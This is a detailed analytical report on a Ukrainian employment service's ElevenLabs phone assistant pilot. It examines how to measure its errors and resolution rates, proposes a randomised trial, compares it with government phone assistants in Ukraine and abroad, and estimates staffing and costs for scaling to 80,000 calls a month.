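An error rate also counts every error equally, though a wrong deadline could cost a caller a month's benefit and a wrong closing time may cost her only a bus fare. Reviewers should therefore separately count errors that could make someone lose money or a legal right. ElevenLabs measured the rate before the voucher rules changed in October, so it can't show how well the assistant handled the change.

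### Why an answered call may not solve anything

A call like Andrii's counts as answered and can be free of factual errors without resolving anything. The pilot's figures on calls, waiting times and errors could all look excellent even if every caller had the same experience.

Asking callers whether they got what they needed would help, but they can't always tell. Meyer and colleagues tested fourteen voice systems on 100 simulated calls to an electricity company about bills and payments, with three attempts at each. An AI played the customer and considered 2,072 of the calls successful, but 54.2% of those failed when the researchers checked what the system had said and done. For example, the simulated customer might hear that its payment was recorded but be unable to check that the amount was right.

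The test was much harder than the Ukrainian assistant's work. The researchers picked difficult combinations of two to four requests, and most failures involved account changes, which the employment service's assistant can't make. One ElevenLabs set-up completed 36.4% of the calls, ranking fifth of fourteen, but that score isn't a forecast for Ukraine. The caller's mistake could still happen there, though. If the assistant gave Olha last January's voucher rules in a pleasant voice, she would probably hang up satisfied.

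Calls with several questions further complicate the count. The systems completed 56.3% of calls with two requests but only 23.8% of those with four, partly because they dropped one request when the customer moved on to the next. The longer calls also contained different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. If a caller asks about registration, benefits and training but gets good answers to only two of these, her call has not been resolved, although a reviewer might record it as resolved.

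### What is missing from the results

As of early December 2026, the ministry doesn't appear to have published its promised evaluation, and no accounts from callers seem to have come out. Checking the results would require at least four more measures.

**Repeat calls** are the best easy-to-measure sign that an answer didn't work. Alibaba counts customers who come back about the same problem within seven days, and 43% of the chats in its experiment led to such a return. The employment service could look for repeated phone numbers in its call log and have somebody check whether the calls were about the same subject. It would need to separate callers like Andrii, whom the assistant could only ask to call again, from those who asked a routine question and still had to call back.

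Hang-ups are harder to interpret. A caller who hangs up during the greeting probably doesn't want to talk to an AI, but one who hangs up after a full answer may have what they need, which is a reasonable guess if they don't ring again within a week. The service should therefore record when in the call people hang up, as well as how many do.

**Satisfaction** ratings would show whether people find the assistant tolerable, but not whether its answers are right. Users of Diia.AI's voice mode can rate each reply and leave a comment, according to InternetUA's *Голосовий помічник у Дія.AI* (2026). Phone callers could give a rating by pressing a key at the end of the call. However, few people leave ratings, and only 17% of the Alibaba chats received one. If 17% of callers respond and 90% of them are pleased, the share of all callers who are pleased could be anything from 15% to 98%. Phoning a random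 sample of callers a week later would give a better answer, because by then some of them will have acted on the advice.

Results for different groups can be far from the average. Suppose 90% of callers speak standard Ukrainian and get wrong answers 1% of the time, while 10% speak surzhyk and get wrong answers 10% of the time. The overall error rate is 1.9%, so ElevenLabs could report "below 2%".

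The assistant's effects may vary with callers' age. In *Voice-based AI in call center customer service*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied a telecommunications company that replaced its recorded phone menu with an older kind of voice AI. Complaints fell, most of all among older customers, women and people who had used the menu a lot. But when the speech recognition failed, customers complained more and asked for a human more often. An assistant might therefore suit older callers well on average but still fail those whose speech it can't recognise.

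The pilot should also report results separately for calls made during alerts. In tests by Meyer and colleagues, street noise did no harm, but a television in the background cut the completion rate from 38.7% to 8.6%. Some systems mistook the broadcast for the caller and responded to it. People talking in a crowded shelter could cause the same problem, even if the shelter isn't especially loud.

### A trial that would fill the gaps

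A fair comparison between the assistant and operators needs similar callers in each group. The assistant now gets mostly night callers and operators get daytime callers, so comparing their results would mix the effect of the assistant with the effect of the time of day. The employment service could solve this by randomly assigning callers to the assistant or an operator during working hours.

Half of the callers, assigned by phone number, would reach the assistant first and could ask for a transfer, while the other half would go straight to an operator. Assigning phone numbers instead of single calls keeps people in the same group when they call again. Callers whom the assistant transfers must also stay in its group for the analysis. Otherwise, the comparison would favor the assistant, because it would be measured on easy questions while the operators' results included the hard ones it transferred.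 Alibaba randomly assigned its 647 workers instead of its customers, but this line has too few operators for that.

The main measure could be the share of callers who ring again about the same matter within seven days. If that share is 43% among callers who speak to operators, as at Alibaba, the trial needs about 1,550 callers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 48%. The line gets roughly 3,200 daytime calls a month, but many would be repeats, so reaching that number of callers would take nearly two months. Detecting a rise of ten percentage points would require only about 390 callers in each group.

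Waiting times need a different design because both groups share the same operators. Every call the assistant takes shortens the queue for everyone else, including the comparison group. For a third month, the service could turn the daytime assistant on for some whole days and off for others, chosen at random, and compare the waits. It could also use those days to check whether operators handle complex cases better when the assistant takes some of the routine ones.

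The trial's length also matters because some effects change over time. In the telecommunications study, the new system at first made customers more likely to ask for a human, but this effect faded, while the fall in complaints lasted. A trial of two or three weeks could have shown only the increase in requests for a human.

No operators work at night to provide a comparison, and leaving half the callers with an unanswered phone would be hard to justify. A better alternative is a recorded message that offers to book a callback for the next morning. The trial would measure whether callers in each group had their question settled within, say, two working days. With about 27 calls a day outside working hours, two months would give some 800 callers in each group. If the callback did just as well, the service would have much less need to run an AI at night, except for callers who need a general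 answer before morning.

Alerts are too unpredictable and probably too rare for a separate experiment. Reviewers could simply check every call.

#### Checking the answers

To judge accuracy, reviewers would draw about 800 of the assistant's calls at random, plus a few hundred more from callers who speak Russian or surzhyk. They should check operators' calls in the same way, because people also misremember rules and mishear questions. Nobody has published how often the employment service's operators make these mistakes, and without that number it is impossible to say whether a 2% error rate is good or bad.

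Reviewers who hear a recording will know whether a person or a machine is speaking, and that could bias their grades. Two people can divide the work to avoid this. One listens to the call and writes down the caller's question and the answer. The other, who knows the employment rules, grades the written answer without knowing who gave it. A second pair should review about a hundred of the same calls to see how often the graders disagree.

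It is best to ask callers their age in an optional question in the follow-up survey, so that the assistant doesn't have to collect it during every call. The survey can also ask what happened after the call, such as whether the employment centre accepted the caller's documents or sent the caller away to get another one.

Somebody other than ElevenLabs should run the trial. Before it starts, the ministry should publish a plan that defines what counts as a resolved call and which results would be good enough to continue. The plan could require that the rate of repeat calls be no more than five percentage points higher than with operators, and that serious errors be no more common. Setting these limits after the trial would make it too easy to choose ones the assistant had already met.

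## Comparing the assistant with others in Ukraine and abroad

In a headline, the Ministry of Economy and Environment of Ukraine calls the system Ukraine's first AI voice assistant for a government hotline. Further down, it makes the narrower claim that nobody had previously used generative AI, which composes its own replies, to receive incoming calls on an official government hotline in Ukraine. The news site Finance.ua leads its summary with the broad wording, "first in Ukraine". ElevenLabs doesn't claim a first in its account of the project.

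### Whether the assistant was Ukraine's first

Mykhailo Fedorov's digital twin, a government AI that answered voice messages aloud, had launched by 27 September 2025, according to glavnoe.in.ua's *Ministry of Digital Transformation launches partnership with ElevenLabs* (2025). Calling the employment service's system "Ukraine's first AI voice assistant" without mentioning the phone is therefore wrong.

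The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine announced a voice mode for Diia.AI on 15 July 2026, six days before the Ministry of Economy announced the employment service's assistant. But the employment service's phone pilot had begun by 2 May, so callers were talking to its assistant before either announcement.

Diia.AI users press a button on the web portal, speak, and get the reply aloud and as text on the screen. The portal saves the text, so a user who mishears a sum can check it, which a phone caller can't do. ElevenLabs supplies the speech synthesis. The Ukrainian company Kitsoft built the voice and text interface and its underlying technology, according to *Ukraine adds voice AI to public services* (Andrews, 2026).

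The Military Institute of Taras Shevchenko National University of Kyiv, known as VIKNU, has an ElevenLabs agent on its admissions page. It answers future cadets and their parents on subjects such as fitness requirements, grades and degree programmes. Setting it up took two days, and it held 32 conversations on its first day, according to Cave, in *Ukraine’s first AI admissions officer is available 24/7 and speaks Ukrainian*. Cave, a consultant to ElevenLabs, first writes that the agent handled 80% of routine questions on day one, then that it reached about 80% "within weeks". The article has no date, but Cave describes voice in Diia as something still to come, so the agent probably predates July 2026. (Cave also dates ElevenLabs' memorandum with the Ministry of Digital Transformation to 2025, which conflicts with the "earlier this year" in the company's account of the phone line.)

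#### Assistants on other Ukrainian phone lines

Private companies were also adding AI to their phone lines. The electricity distributor DTEK Networks was testing a voice bot that tells customers about power cuts and takes meter readings, according to dev.ua's *DTEK is developing an AI bot that will receive indicators*. The report is undated and doesn't specify whether the bot uses a language model.

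*AI Voice Agent*, a freelance developer's advertisement on Freelancehunt, describes a better challenger. The system answers about 20,000 calls a month for a vehicle-hire startup, using Whisper to recognise Ukrainian and Russian, GPT-4o-mini to generate replies, and voices from ElevenLabs and Microsoft. An advertisement without a client's name or a date proves little, but it is a good reason not to call the employment service's assistant the first generative AI on any Ukrainian phone line.

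Other contact centres use AI only to help their staff. Microsoft (2025) reports that operators at YASNO, an energy supplier in the DTEK group, cut their average time per enquiry from 4.5 minutes to 3.5 with an AI that finds information for them. Vodafone Ukraine uses AI to listen to every call to its contact centres, according to dev.ua's *AI for Vodafone contact centers listens to 100% of calls*. Neither system answers the phone, so neither affects the claim. The employment service's earlier AI tool, described in dev.ua's *Analyze resumes and offer vacancies*, matches people's CVs to jobs.

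The only known project that could disprove the narrow claim is the Ministry of Digital Transformation's. Its acting minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, presented a voice version of the ministry's AI consultant at Forbes AI Day 2026, apparently in early April. dev.ua's *The state gets a voice* reports that the text version had processed over 90% of requests and that the voice version would answer the ministry's hotline around the clock. If the voice version launched within a few weeks of the presentation, it could have preceded the employment service's assistant. There seems to be no report of a launch, but ElevenLabs works on both projects and would presumably know which came first.

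| Assistant | Owner | Date | Channel | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedorov's digital twin | Ministry of Digital Transformation | September 2025 | Chatbot with voice messages | ElevenLabs voice |
| VIKNU admissions agent | State military institute | Undated, probably before July 2026 | Web page | ElevenLabs agent |
| AI consultant | Ministry of Digital Transformation | Phone version announced around April 2026 | Text chat, phone planned | ElevenLabs voice |
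| Employment service's assistant | Ministry of Economy | Taking calls by 2 May 2026 | Phone | ElevenLabs agent |
| Diia.AI voice mode | Ministry of Digital Transformation | 15 July 2026 | Web portal | ElevenLabs voice, Kitsoft platform |
| DTEK Networks' voice bot | Private company | Undated, in pilot | Phone | Not published |
| Vehicle-hire agent | Private startup | Undated | Phone | Whisper, GPT-4o-mini, ElevenLabs and Microsoft voices |

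Nothing in the public record contradicts the narrow claim that the assistant is the first to use generative AI on an official government hotline. The headline is easier to disprove because it leaves out "generative", so an older scripted bot with speech recognition on a city's or ministry's line would be enough. State-owned banks and the post office could have used generative AI on their phone lines earlier without disproving the narrow claim, because most people wouldn't call their customer lines official government hotlines.

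AI was not necessarily the only way to answer more calls. On 1 June 2026, Ukraine's Pension Fund moved its phone consultations to a single contact centre that is open from 8:00 to 20:00 on weekdays and 8:00 to 14:00 on Saturdays, according to hmh.news' *From June 1, the Pension Fund will provide telephone consultations*. That is 66 hours a week, compared with 40 for a line that works five eight-hour days. Longer hours would let people like Andrii, whose benefit was late, call in the early evening and talk to someone who could open their file, but they wouldn't help at 2 a.m. or during an air raid alert.

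### How many calls assistants abroad take off the staff

Phone assistants in other countries have handled far more calls than the Ukrainian pilot, so their results are a useful check on the pilot's. The best documented assistant answers the national phone line of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits. Auditors from the SSA's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) recalculated the agency's figures for the year to September 2025 in *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025).

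The line received about 94 million calls that year. Automation handled 37% of them and employees 35%. Another 25% ended without service, mostly because callers gave up, and 3% got a message that the lines were full. The automation includes a bot that answers 74 common questions and menus that let callers check a claim or order a replacement Medicare card.

Derby City Council in England has a closer technical match in Darcie, an assistant it introduced in 2023 to answer questions about bin collections, planning applications, adult social care and other council services. The council added generative AI to the phone version in May 2025. By then, Darcie and the council's housing assistant, Ali, had handled over 2 million enquiries, and the council says they resolved 44% without staff. After the upgrade, Darcie responded directly to 57% of enquiries. The difference doesn't show how much generative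 AI helped, because the 57% figure covers only Darcie and was published within weeks of the upgrade.

The closest match in subject matter may be the benefits line of Russia's Social Fund, where an assistant answers questions about pension contributions, family benefits and how to change the way payments arrive. In *Virtual assistant processes one in every five Social Fund requests*, the fund claims that the assistant deals with over 20% of incoming requests by itself and that the contact centre handles up to 500,000 requests a day. That many is hard to believe as a daily norm, because even with the assistant taking a fifth of them, the centre's 2,000 or so operators would have 200 each a day, twice as many as the operators on Moscow's city lines take.

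Moscow's assistant has answered calls since 2014. It had taken more than 200 million calls by spring 2026 and now handles 3 million enquiries a month across 16 lines, according to the city news agency Moskva. The busiest lines use language models. Moskva later reported the city's claim that over half of all enquiries now need no operator, though that may refer only to the lines the assistant serves.

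| Service | Volume | Share handled without staff | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security | 94 million calls a year | 37% of all calls | Agency data, recalculated by auditors |
| Derby | Over 2 million enquiries since 2023 | 44% | The council |
| Derby after the upgrade | Not given | 57% | The council |
| Russia's Social Fund | Up to 500,000 requests a day | Over 20% | The fund |
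| Moscow | 3 million enquiries a month to the assistant | Over half | The city |

The share of calls an assistant resolves depends heavily on what it is allowed to do. Moscow's assistant takes meter readings and books doctors' appointments. The Ukrainian vehicle-hire agent supposedly resolves 80% of its calls, but it can look up a customer's record and act on it, and four problems, such as a lock that wouldn't work, used to take up 80% of the operators' time. The employment service's assistant can only give information, so even a very good one would resolve a smaller share of its calls.

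Many people who phone an employment service also want more than information. Donetsk Regional Employment Center's *A Voice of Support That’s Always There* (2025) describes a veteran who was hesitating about retraining and a displaced woman who couldn't find work until a specialist helped her see openings she had missed. The centre chose these stories to promote its hotline, but they are plausible examples of calls where a correct general answer would not be enough.

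According to the same article, "hundreds" of people call every day. At 200 per working day, that would be about 4,400 calls a month, more than the national line received during the pilot. Unless the centre is exaggerating, many of the calls go to regional lines, and the pilot's callers may not be typical of everyone who calls an employment centre.

A high share of calls finished by the assistant alone isn't always a good sign, either. Derby could reach 100% by removing the option to speak to an adviser. Peel Regional Police in Canada put an AI voice on a non-emergency line that gets about 300,000 calls a year. It transfers callers immediately if it can't help or doesn't understand them, and callers can ask for a person at any time, according to the force's *Peel Police Introduce AI Tool to Improve Non-Emergency Call Handling*. The force hasn't reported results, but this rule should lower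 the share of calls that the assistant finishes alone while sparing callers a lot of repetition.

### What the agencies counted as success

The US figures show that a count of "handled" calls can be too high. Until April 2025, the Social Security Administration counted each automated response as a separate call, so someone who asked how to replace a Social Security card and then where the nearest office was counted as two handled calls. The agency's reported number of automated calls rose from about 300,000 a month in one year to almost 2.9 million a month in the next. The new phone system could do much more than the old one, but double counting may explain some of the increase. The agency's Office of the Inspector General does not estimate how much.

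Even a correct count shows only that automation gave a response and the caller didn't go on to an employee. Between May and September 2025, after the correction, another 3.8 million callers hung up before the automated system gave them an answer or completed a task. If automation was handling calls at its yearly average rate, roughly a fifth of the people whose calls ended in the system hung up this way.

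The agency can't tell how many of the others got what they needed. It reports that 87% of callers who answered a survey had their issue resolved on first contact, but it offers the survey only to people who spoke to an employee. Callers who dealt only with the bot can leave feedback on the website, though few are likely to. The equivalent for the Ukrainian line would be asking only daytime callers how well the night service works.

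The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), surveys people who use its voice bots about whether they were satisfied, whether the bot was easy to use and whether it helped with their issue. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, considers this inadequate and asks in its *MSP #3* for a measure of whether the bot actually resolved the taxpayer's problem. The IRS replied by describing its existing surveys again.

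Erin Collins, who heads the Taxpayer Advocate Service, told Congress that taxpayers were widely complaining about unhelpful AI tools, MeriTalk reports. Human staff get complaints as well, and the bots can't be compared with them without a count of complaints per thousand conversations.

The IRS also has a much stricter measure, "first touch resolution", which it could apply to automated calls. The Taxpayer Advocate Service explains that this is a phone call or office visit after which the same taxpayer doesn't call or visit again for 90 days. Alibaba's limit is seven days.

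Ninety days is too long for an employment service to use as its only period for counting repeat calls. Someone might register as unemployed in March, ask about benefits in April and apply for a voucher in May, with all three calls handled correctly. But a seven-day period would miss a repeat call from Iryna, who lost her benefit weeks after hearing the wrong deadline. The Ukrainian service could use seven days for its main figure, and staff could check a sample of callers who rang again within 90 days to see whether an earlier answer had caused the new problem.

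### How often human staff give wrong answers

For human staff at the IRS, auditors have measured the error rate that is missing for the Ukrainian operators. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, or TIGTA, drew a random sample of 200 calls from nearly 3.8 million that the IRS recorded between February and May 2025. In TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), the auditors found poor service in 52 of the calls (26%). They noted these problems, some of which occurred in the same call:

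| Problem | Times found in 200 calls |
|---|---|
| Dropped, disconnected or not transferred | 22 |
| Kept on hold too long | 20 |
| Inaccurate information | 14 |
| Discourteous or unclear service | 7 |

Fourteen inaccurate answers in 200 calls is an error rate of about 7%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4% to 11%. ElevenLabs reports an error rate below 2% for the Ukrainian assistant, but the comparison is biased in the assistant's favor. The IRS staff were dealing with tax debts, identity theft and disputed returns, often with the person's account open, while the assistant answers general questions and passes on any that require a file. TIGTA also counted some failures that ElevenLabs might not, such as asking too few questions to understand the problem.

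In nine of the 200 calls, the employee promised a transfer that never took place. ElevenLabs' figure of zero transfers to an unavailable line can't be compared with TIGTA's count, which also includes transfers that never started.

TIGTA has also audited the IRS's text chats. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) identified 29 automated responses and 44 keywords or questions for which the chatbots gave too little information or failed to recognise what the user wanted, according to FedScoop. The IRS began fixing these gaps after the auditors pointed them out, though it had introduced chatbots in December 2021 and had years to look for them itself. A language model can word its answers in many different ways, which makes an outside check both harder and more necessary.

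The same audit found that for 2023 and 2024, the IRS had 635,684 codes recording how live chats with its staff had ended, but only 613,056 chats. MeriTalk uses the larger number as the number of chats and reports that the IRS classified 290,181 as resolved. That would be 46% or 47%, depending on which total is right, but the auditors didn't trust the data enough to calculate a rate. Before the Ukrainian ministry publishes a share of resolved calls, somebody should check that each call appears in the log exactly once.

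### What happened to waiting times

The average time to answer on the US Social Security line was 15 minutes for the year. This counted only time spent on hold before reaching an employee. Anyone who accepted the first offer of a callback was counted as waiting zero minutes, although callbacks took an average of 108.6 minutes to arrive.

Employees spoke to 23.8 million people through callbacks and 9.3 million who had stayed on the line. Adding the wait for a callback gives the average time it took to reach an employee:

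15 + (23.8 / 33.1) × 108.6 ≈ 93 minutes

The published 15 minutes was accurate by the agency's definition, and many people prefer a callback to waiting on hold. But anyone who read it as the time needed to speak to someone would have been wrong by more than an hour. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) pointed out the same gap. The Ukrainian average of 18 seconds also needs a definition, especially if the service adds callbacks for people who ring at night.

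If the Ukrainian service offers callbacks, it should carry over any that staff haven't made by the end of the day. The US Social Security Administration cancels them, and a Ukrainian service that did the same would lose every request made at 9 p.m.

Automation also wasn't the only reason the US waits got shorter. In July 2025, the agency started assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national line, and the average time to answer fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Nextgov reports fears that this would worsen service at local offices, which were already short of staff, but the auditors didn't examine the effect there. The Ukrainian ministry should therefore publish staffing figures along with the waits.

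The Social Security Administration also kept changing which figures it put on its website. It added 13 measures in March 2025, kept only three of them in April while adding others, and removed callback wait times in July. The auditors were told that these choices reflected what successive leaders considered important, and the agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year. This is another reason to settle on the Ukrainian measures in advance.

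### Experiments with AI voices on the phone

The agencies' figures can't isolate the effect of an AI voice because other things changed at the same time. Randomised experiments can measure that effect directly, though the ones below took place in businesses.

In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to get a sales call from a voice bot or a human worker. When the bot didn't reveal that it was a bot, it sold as much as skilled workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it revealed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt, apparently because they considered the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

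This matters for any greeting that identifies the Ukrainian assistant as an AI. But the customers in the experiment hadn't asked for the call and lost nothing by ending it. Somebody who rings about unemployment benefit has a reason to stay on the line, particularly at night, when hanging up means getting no answer until morning. The drop should therefore be much smaller, and would probably be largest during working hours, when callers know operators are available. The experiment is also from 2019, and AI voices and people's familiarity with AI have changed a lot since then.

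In a later experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice, or to a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 18% more people starting work, and applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally. Of those who had a choice, 78% picked the AI.

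So job seekers don't necessarily refuse to talk to a machine, even when a lot depends on the conversation. But in an interview the AI asks the questions and the applicant knows the answers. The employment service's assistant has to answer callers' questions, and if it gets the rules on training vouchers wrong, somebody could miss out on money they are entitled to. The applicants were also seeking jobs in call centres, so most were probably comfortable on the phone.

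The telecommunications study by Wang and colleagues is closer to the Ukrainian case in that its customers were calling for help. But the voice AI in that study replaced a recorded menu, while the employment service's daytime callers already reached operators quickly, so they have less to gain from a voice assistant.

In a small public demonstration, the company GL.ua had a voice AI phone two places to eat in Vinnytsia and place orders, and the staff didn't immediately realise it was a bot, according to dev.ua's *Vinnytsia IT company taught AI to call institutions instead of a person*. Two calls arranged by the developer can't show how often people are fooled, but they show that it can happen, which strengthens the case for an explicit announcement at the start of each call.

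### What the comparisons suggest about the Ukrainian results

Results from abroad make the most pessimistic reading of the pilot's 20% figure, that the assistant resolved only a fifth of the routine questions it received, less likely. Derby's assistants dealt with 44% of a broad mix of enquiries without staff, and a US bot with 74 prepared answers helped automate over a third of all calls. A newer system that receives only general questions should do better than 20%, unless callers hang up on it or it often misunderstands Ukrainian. This favours the other reading, that 20% of routine daytime questions went to the assistant, but only weakly, because the foreign services counted responses rather than solved problems.

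An error rate below 2% is also believable for simple questions with approved answers. But the IRS learned of dozens of gaps in its chatbots only when outsiders examined them, even though it had far more time than the pilot's 80 days. An independent review of the Ukrainian calls would probably find mistakes that ElevenLabs missed, though not necessarily enough to raise the error rate above that of human operators.

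The comparisons provide less support for the claim that the assistant shortened the wait to 18 seconds. The clearest improvement on the US line coincided with 1,000 extra employees starting work, and the line's published average left out most of the time people spent waiting. The assistant's effect on Ukraine's daytime callers therefore remains unknown.

Another employment service would make a better comparison than a city council or tax authority. The Czech Labour Office's phone assistant, Eva, is an obvious candidate. The two services could compare repeat calls and errors on the same questions, such as which documents a person needs to register.

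## Planning for 80,000 calls a month

Deputy minister Oleksandr Tsybort says the next step is to scale the assistant from around 4,000 calls a month to 80,000. Neither the Ministry of Economy and Environment of Ukraine nor ElevenLabs gives a date, but both tie the growth to a change in what the contact centre does. The ministry says the hotline is turning into a "remote public service center", where people could get things done by phone as well as ask questions. ElevenLabs adds that the employment service is moving to a "proactive model", in which it offers help before people ask.

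### The strategy behind the growth

The fullest account of that model is the employment service's strategy to 2030, which the board of the state unemployment insurance fund approved on 1 December 2026. The service wrote it with the consultancy Korn Ferry and with support from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The strategy responds to a shortage of workers: in 2025, 38.5% of all firms and 65.6% of large ones had trouble hiring, while more than 5 million Ukrainians were outside the official economy, Dengi.ua reports.

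The strategy has five parts:

- finding people who need work but don't come to an employment centre, and reacting early when jobs are at risk
- helping employers, especially small and medium-sized ones, to forecast which staff they will need
- basing training on shortages and forecasts, with more short courses
- giving each jobseeker individual support, with a digital plan and a single system for managing cases
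- setting up an analysis centre and using Obrii, the ministry's digital labour market platform, to simplify internal procedures

The action plan runs to 2028, but the ministry wants the main changes in place by the end of 2027. Dengi.ua reports that deputy minister Daria Marchak wants to measure success mainly by how many people find work, and that the ministry will include the reform's stages in the performance targets of the service's leaders. Neither of the site's two reports on the strategy mentions the assistant, the phone line or the 80,000 calls.

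The first and fourth parts would bring in more calls. People the service contacts about a job will call back with questions, and people with individual plans will call to change them. Most of those calls concern the caller's own case, and the assistant can't open case files. The share of calls it can resolve may well fall as the line grows, so the pilot's resolution rates are an unreliable basis for planning.

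Obrii could increase or reduce the number of calls, depending on how well its services work. The ministry planned to roll out these services during 2026 and 2027, InternetUA reports.

### New callers or old ones on a new number

Neither partner has explained whether the extra 76,000 calls would come from new callers or from people who now call regional offices. Both are plausible given the published figures.

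The employment centre for Donetsk region may get about 4,400 calls a month, and seventeen regions as busy as that would supply nearly all of the 76,000. Ukraine has more than 17 regions, so the ministry could reach its target just by redirecting their phone numbers, without one extra person asking for help. (Donetsk may be unusual, because so many of its residents have fled.)

New demand could also bring the line to about 80,000 calls a month. *"Обрій" за мільйони доларів* (Економічна правда, 2026) reports that the government first hoped Obrii would bring 4.5 million people into the labour market by 2030, and later cut this to 2 million. Two million people over the four years from 2027 to 2030 is about 42,000 a month. If each of them called twice, the line would get about 83,000 calls a month.

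A target of 80,000 calls a month is plausible for this service. It found jobs for more than 181,000 people in seven months, according to Кабінет Міністрів України's *За 7 місяців Державна служба зайнятості працевлаштувала понад 181 тисячу осіб*. That is about 26,000 people a month, so the target is about three calls for each person who gets a job.

Staffing depends heavily on whether the calls are new or move from regional offices. If they move, some of the staff who already answer them could join the national contact centre or take its calls from where they are. If they are new, the service needs new capacity. The ministry could find out by counting the calls to every regional number for a month before redirecting any.

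### How many operators the line would need

If all 80,000 calls came in working hours, spread evenly over 22 eight-hour days, the line would receive about 455 calls an hour. At four minutes each, that is 30.3 hours of talking every hour, so answering them all would take at least 31 operators working without a pause. Four minutes is a guess, but it fits the 3.5 to 4.5 minutes that Microsoft reports for the energy supplier YASNO.

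Calls don't arrive at neat intervals, so the line needs some spare operators. The standard way to work out how many is the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. Let *A* be the load (30.3 here), *N* the number of operators and *T* the average length of a call. First calculate two quantities:

*X* = (*A*ᴺ / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *A*)

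*S* = 1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)!

The chance that a caller has to wait is *P* = *X* / (*S* + *X*), and the average wait, counting those who don't wait at all, is

*P* × *T* / (*N* − *A*)

With 31 operators, the average wait is nearly five minutes. With 33 it is 47 seconds, and with 35 it is 16 seconds. When a contact centre is running close to its limit, two absences can therefore make waits much longer.

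The table uses the pilot's 18 seconds as the longest acceptable average wait. It also assumes that operators are available for calls for 70% of their paid hours, and that leave, illness, breaks and training take up the rest.

| Calls the assistant resolves | Calls left per hour | Operators needed at once | Average wait | Operators on the payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 455 | 35 | 16 seconds | 50 |
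| 6% | 427 | 33 | 17 seconds | 48 |
| 25% | 341 | 27 | 17 seconds | 39 |
| 50% | 227 | 19 | 16 seconds | 28 |

The first two shares above zero come from the pilot, where the assistant took about 25% of all calls but at most about 6% of those in working hours. These figures count calls the assistant took, while the table covers calls it resolved, so even 6% may be too high. Moscow claims half for its city lines, but the Ukrainian assistant would probably need access to files to reach that share.

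If a fifth of the calls came outside working hours, as in the pilot, the line would need 29 daytime operators instead of 35, even if the assistant resolved no daytime questions. But if a third of the 16,000 night callers had to call again in the morning because their question was about their own file, they would add over 5,300 daytime calls a month, enough to keep two operators talking constantly.

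ElevenLabs describes 80,000 calls as far more than new hires alone could cover. The formula only modestly supports that claim. Under the same assumptions, today's 4,000 calls need four operators at once, or six on the payroll. Twenty times as many calls need about nine times as many operators, because operators in a large team spend less time idle. Without the assistant, the service would have to hire 44 more people. That is a lot for a small contact centre, but possible for a national service that may also be taking calls off its regional staff.

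Call length is a bigger worry. Walking someone through registration could easily take eight minutes, which would double the load to the equivalent of 61 operators talking constantly.

Erlang C overstates long waits because it assumes that nobody hangs up. Real lines also have a Monday morning rush, so spreading calls evenly across the week understates the load at that time. A planner should run the formula on the busiest hour of the week.

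### After an air raid alert

If an alert sends all the operators to shelters for an hour, about 455 people will call in that time, and without the assistant none of them will get through. If half try again once the operators are back, that adds 227 calls to the normal flow. Thirty-five operators can take 525 calls an hour, which leaves room for only 70 extra, so the backlog would take more than three hours to clear.

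If the assistant resolves 25% of the calls and the service cuts its staff to 27 operators to match, the backlog shrinks to about 170 calls. Clearing it still takes about two hours and forty minutes, because the spare capacity shrinks too. With all 35 operators, it would take under an hour. A service that expects alerts therefore has a good reason not to cut staff in full proportion to the calls the assistant resolves.

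During the alert, the assistant would be holding about 30 conversations at once. The largest plan with a published price allows 40, according to ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs*, and about one call in 60 would arrive when all 40 places were full. ElevenLabs' *Burst pricing* describes an option to go up to three times over the limit at double the price per minute. The platform gives the extra calls lower priority for speech processing, so those callers may wait longer for each reply. Beyond that, it rejects calls unless the customer has switched on a queue. A ministry would presumably negotiate a higher limit, which enterprise customers can do.

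### Four hundred wrong answers

If the assistant takes a quarter of 80,000 monthly calls, it handles 20,000. ElevenLabs reports an error rate of no more than 2% for the pilot. At 2%, the assistant would give a wrong answer in 400 calls a month, or about 13 a day. At the pilot's volume, the same rate means about 20 such calls a month, and one person could look into each of them.

The true number could be quite different, since ElevenLabs hasn't explained how it counted. If it had checked 200 calls and found three errors, for example, the real rate could still be 4.3%, or 860 calls a month. Operators make mistakes too, and nobody has published how often.

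The biggest change with scale is that the assistant can give many callers the same wrong answer. An operator who misremembers the voucher rules misleads only the people who reach that operator, while an outdated passage in the knowledge base can mislead everyone who asks. If one in 50 of the assistant's calls were about vouchers, a rule change that took a week to reach the knowledge base would give more than 90 people the old answer. Once someone notices the mistake, it is also quicker to fix, because correcting one text corrects all later answers. The service should be able to find and contact the people who called before the correction, which requires keeping their numbers and the subject of each call for at least a few weeks.

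### What it would cost

Neither the ministry's announcement nor ElevenLabs' account of the project gives a price or identifies a contract. Ukrainian public bodies normally publish their purchases on Prozorro, the state procurement platform, so a paid contract for the larger service should appear there, unless a donor or ElevenLabs covers the cost.

ElevenLabs' list price is 8 US cents a minute. *How much does ElevenAgents cost?* explains that the company bills for the whole connection, discounts silences longer than ten seconds by 95%, and charges separately for the language model. It doesn't give a standard price for the model, so the estimates below add two cents a minute as a guess. They leave out taxes and the phone company's charges. Large customers get discounts, so the ministry may pay much less.

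At ten cents a minute, 20,000 four-minute calls cost $8,000 a month. That is about 358,000 hryvnias at the central bank rate Delo.ua showed when the ministry announced the assistant, 44.70 to the dollar.

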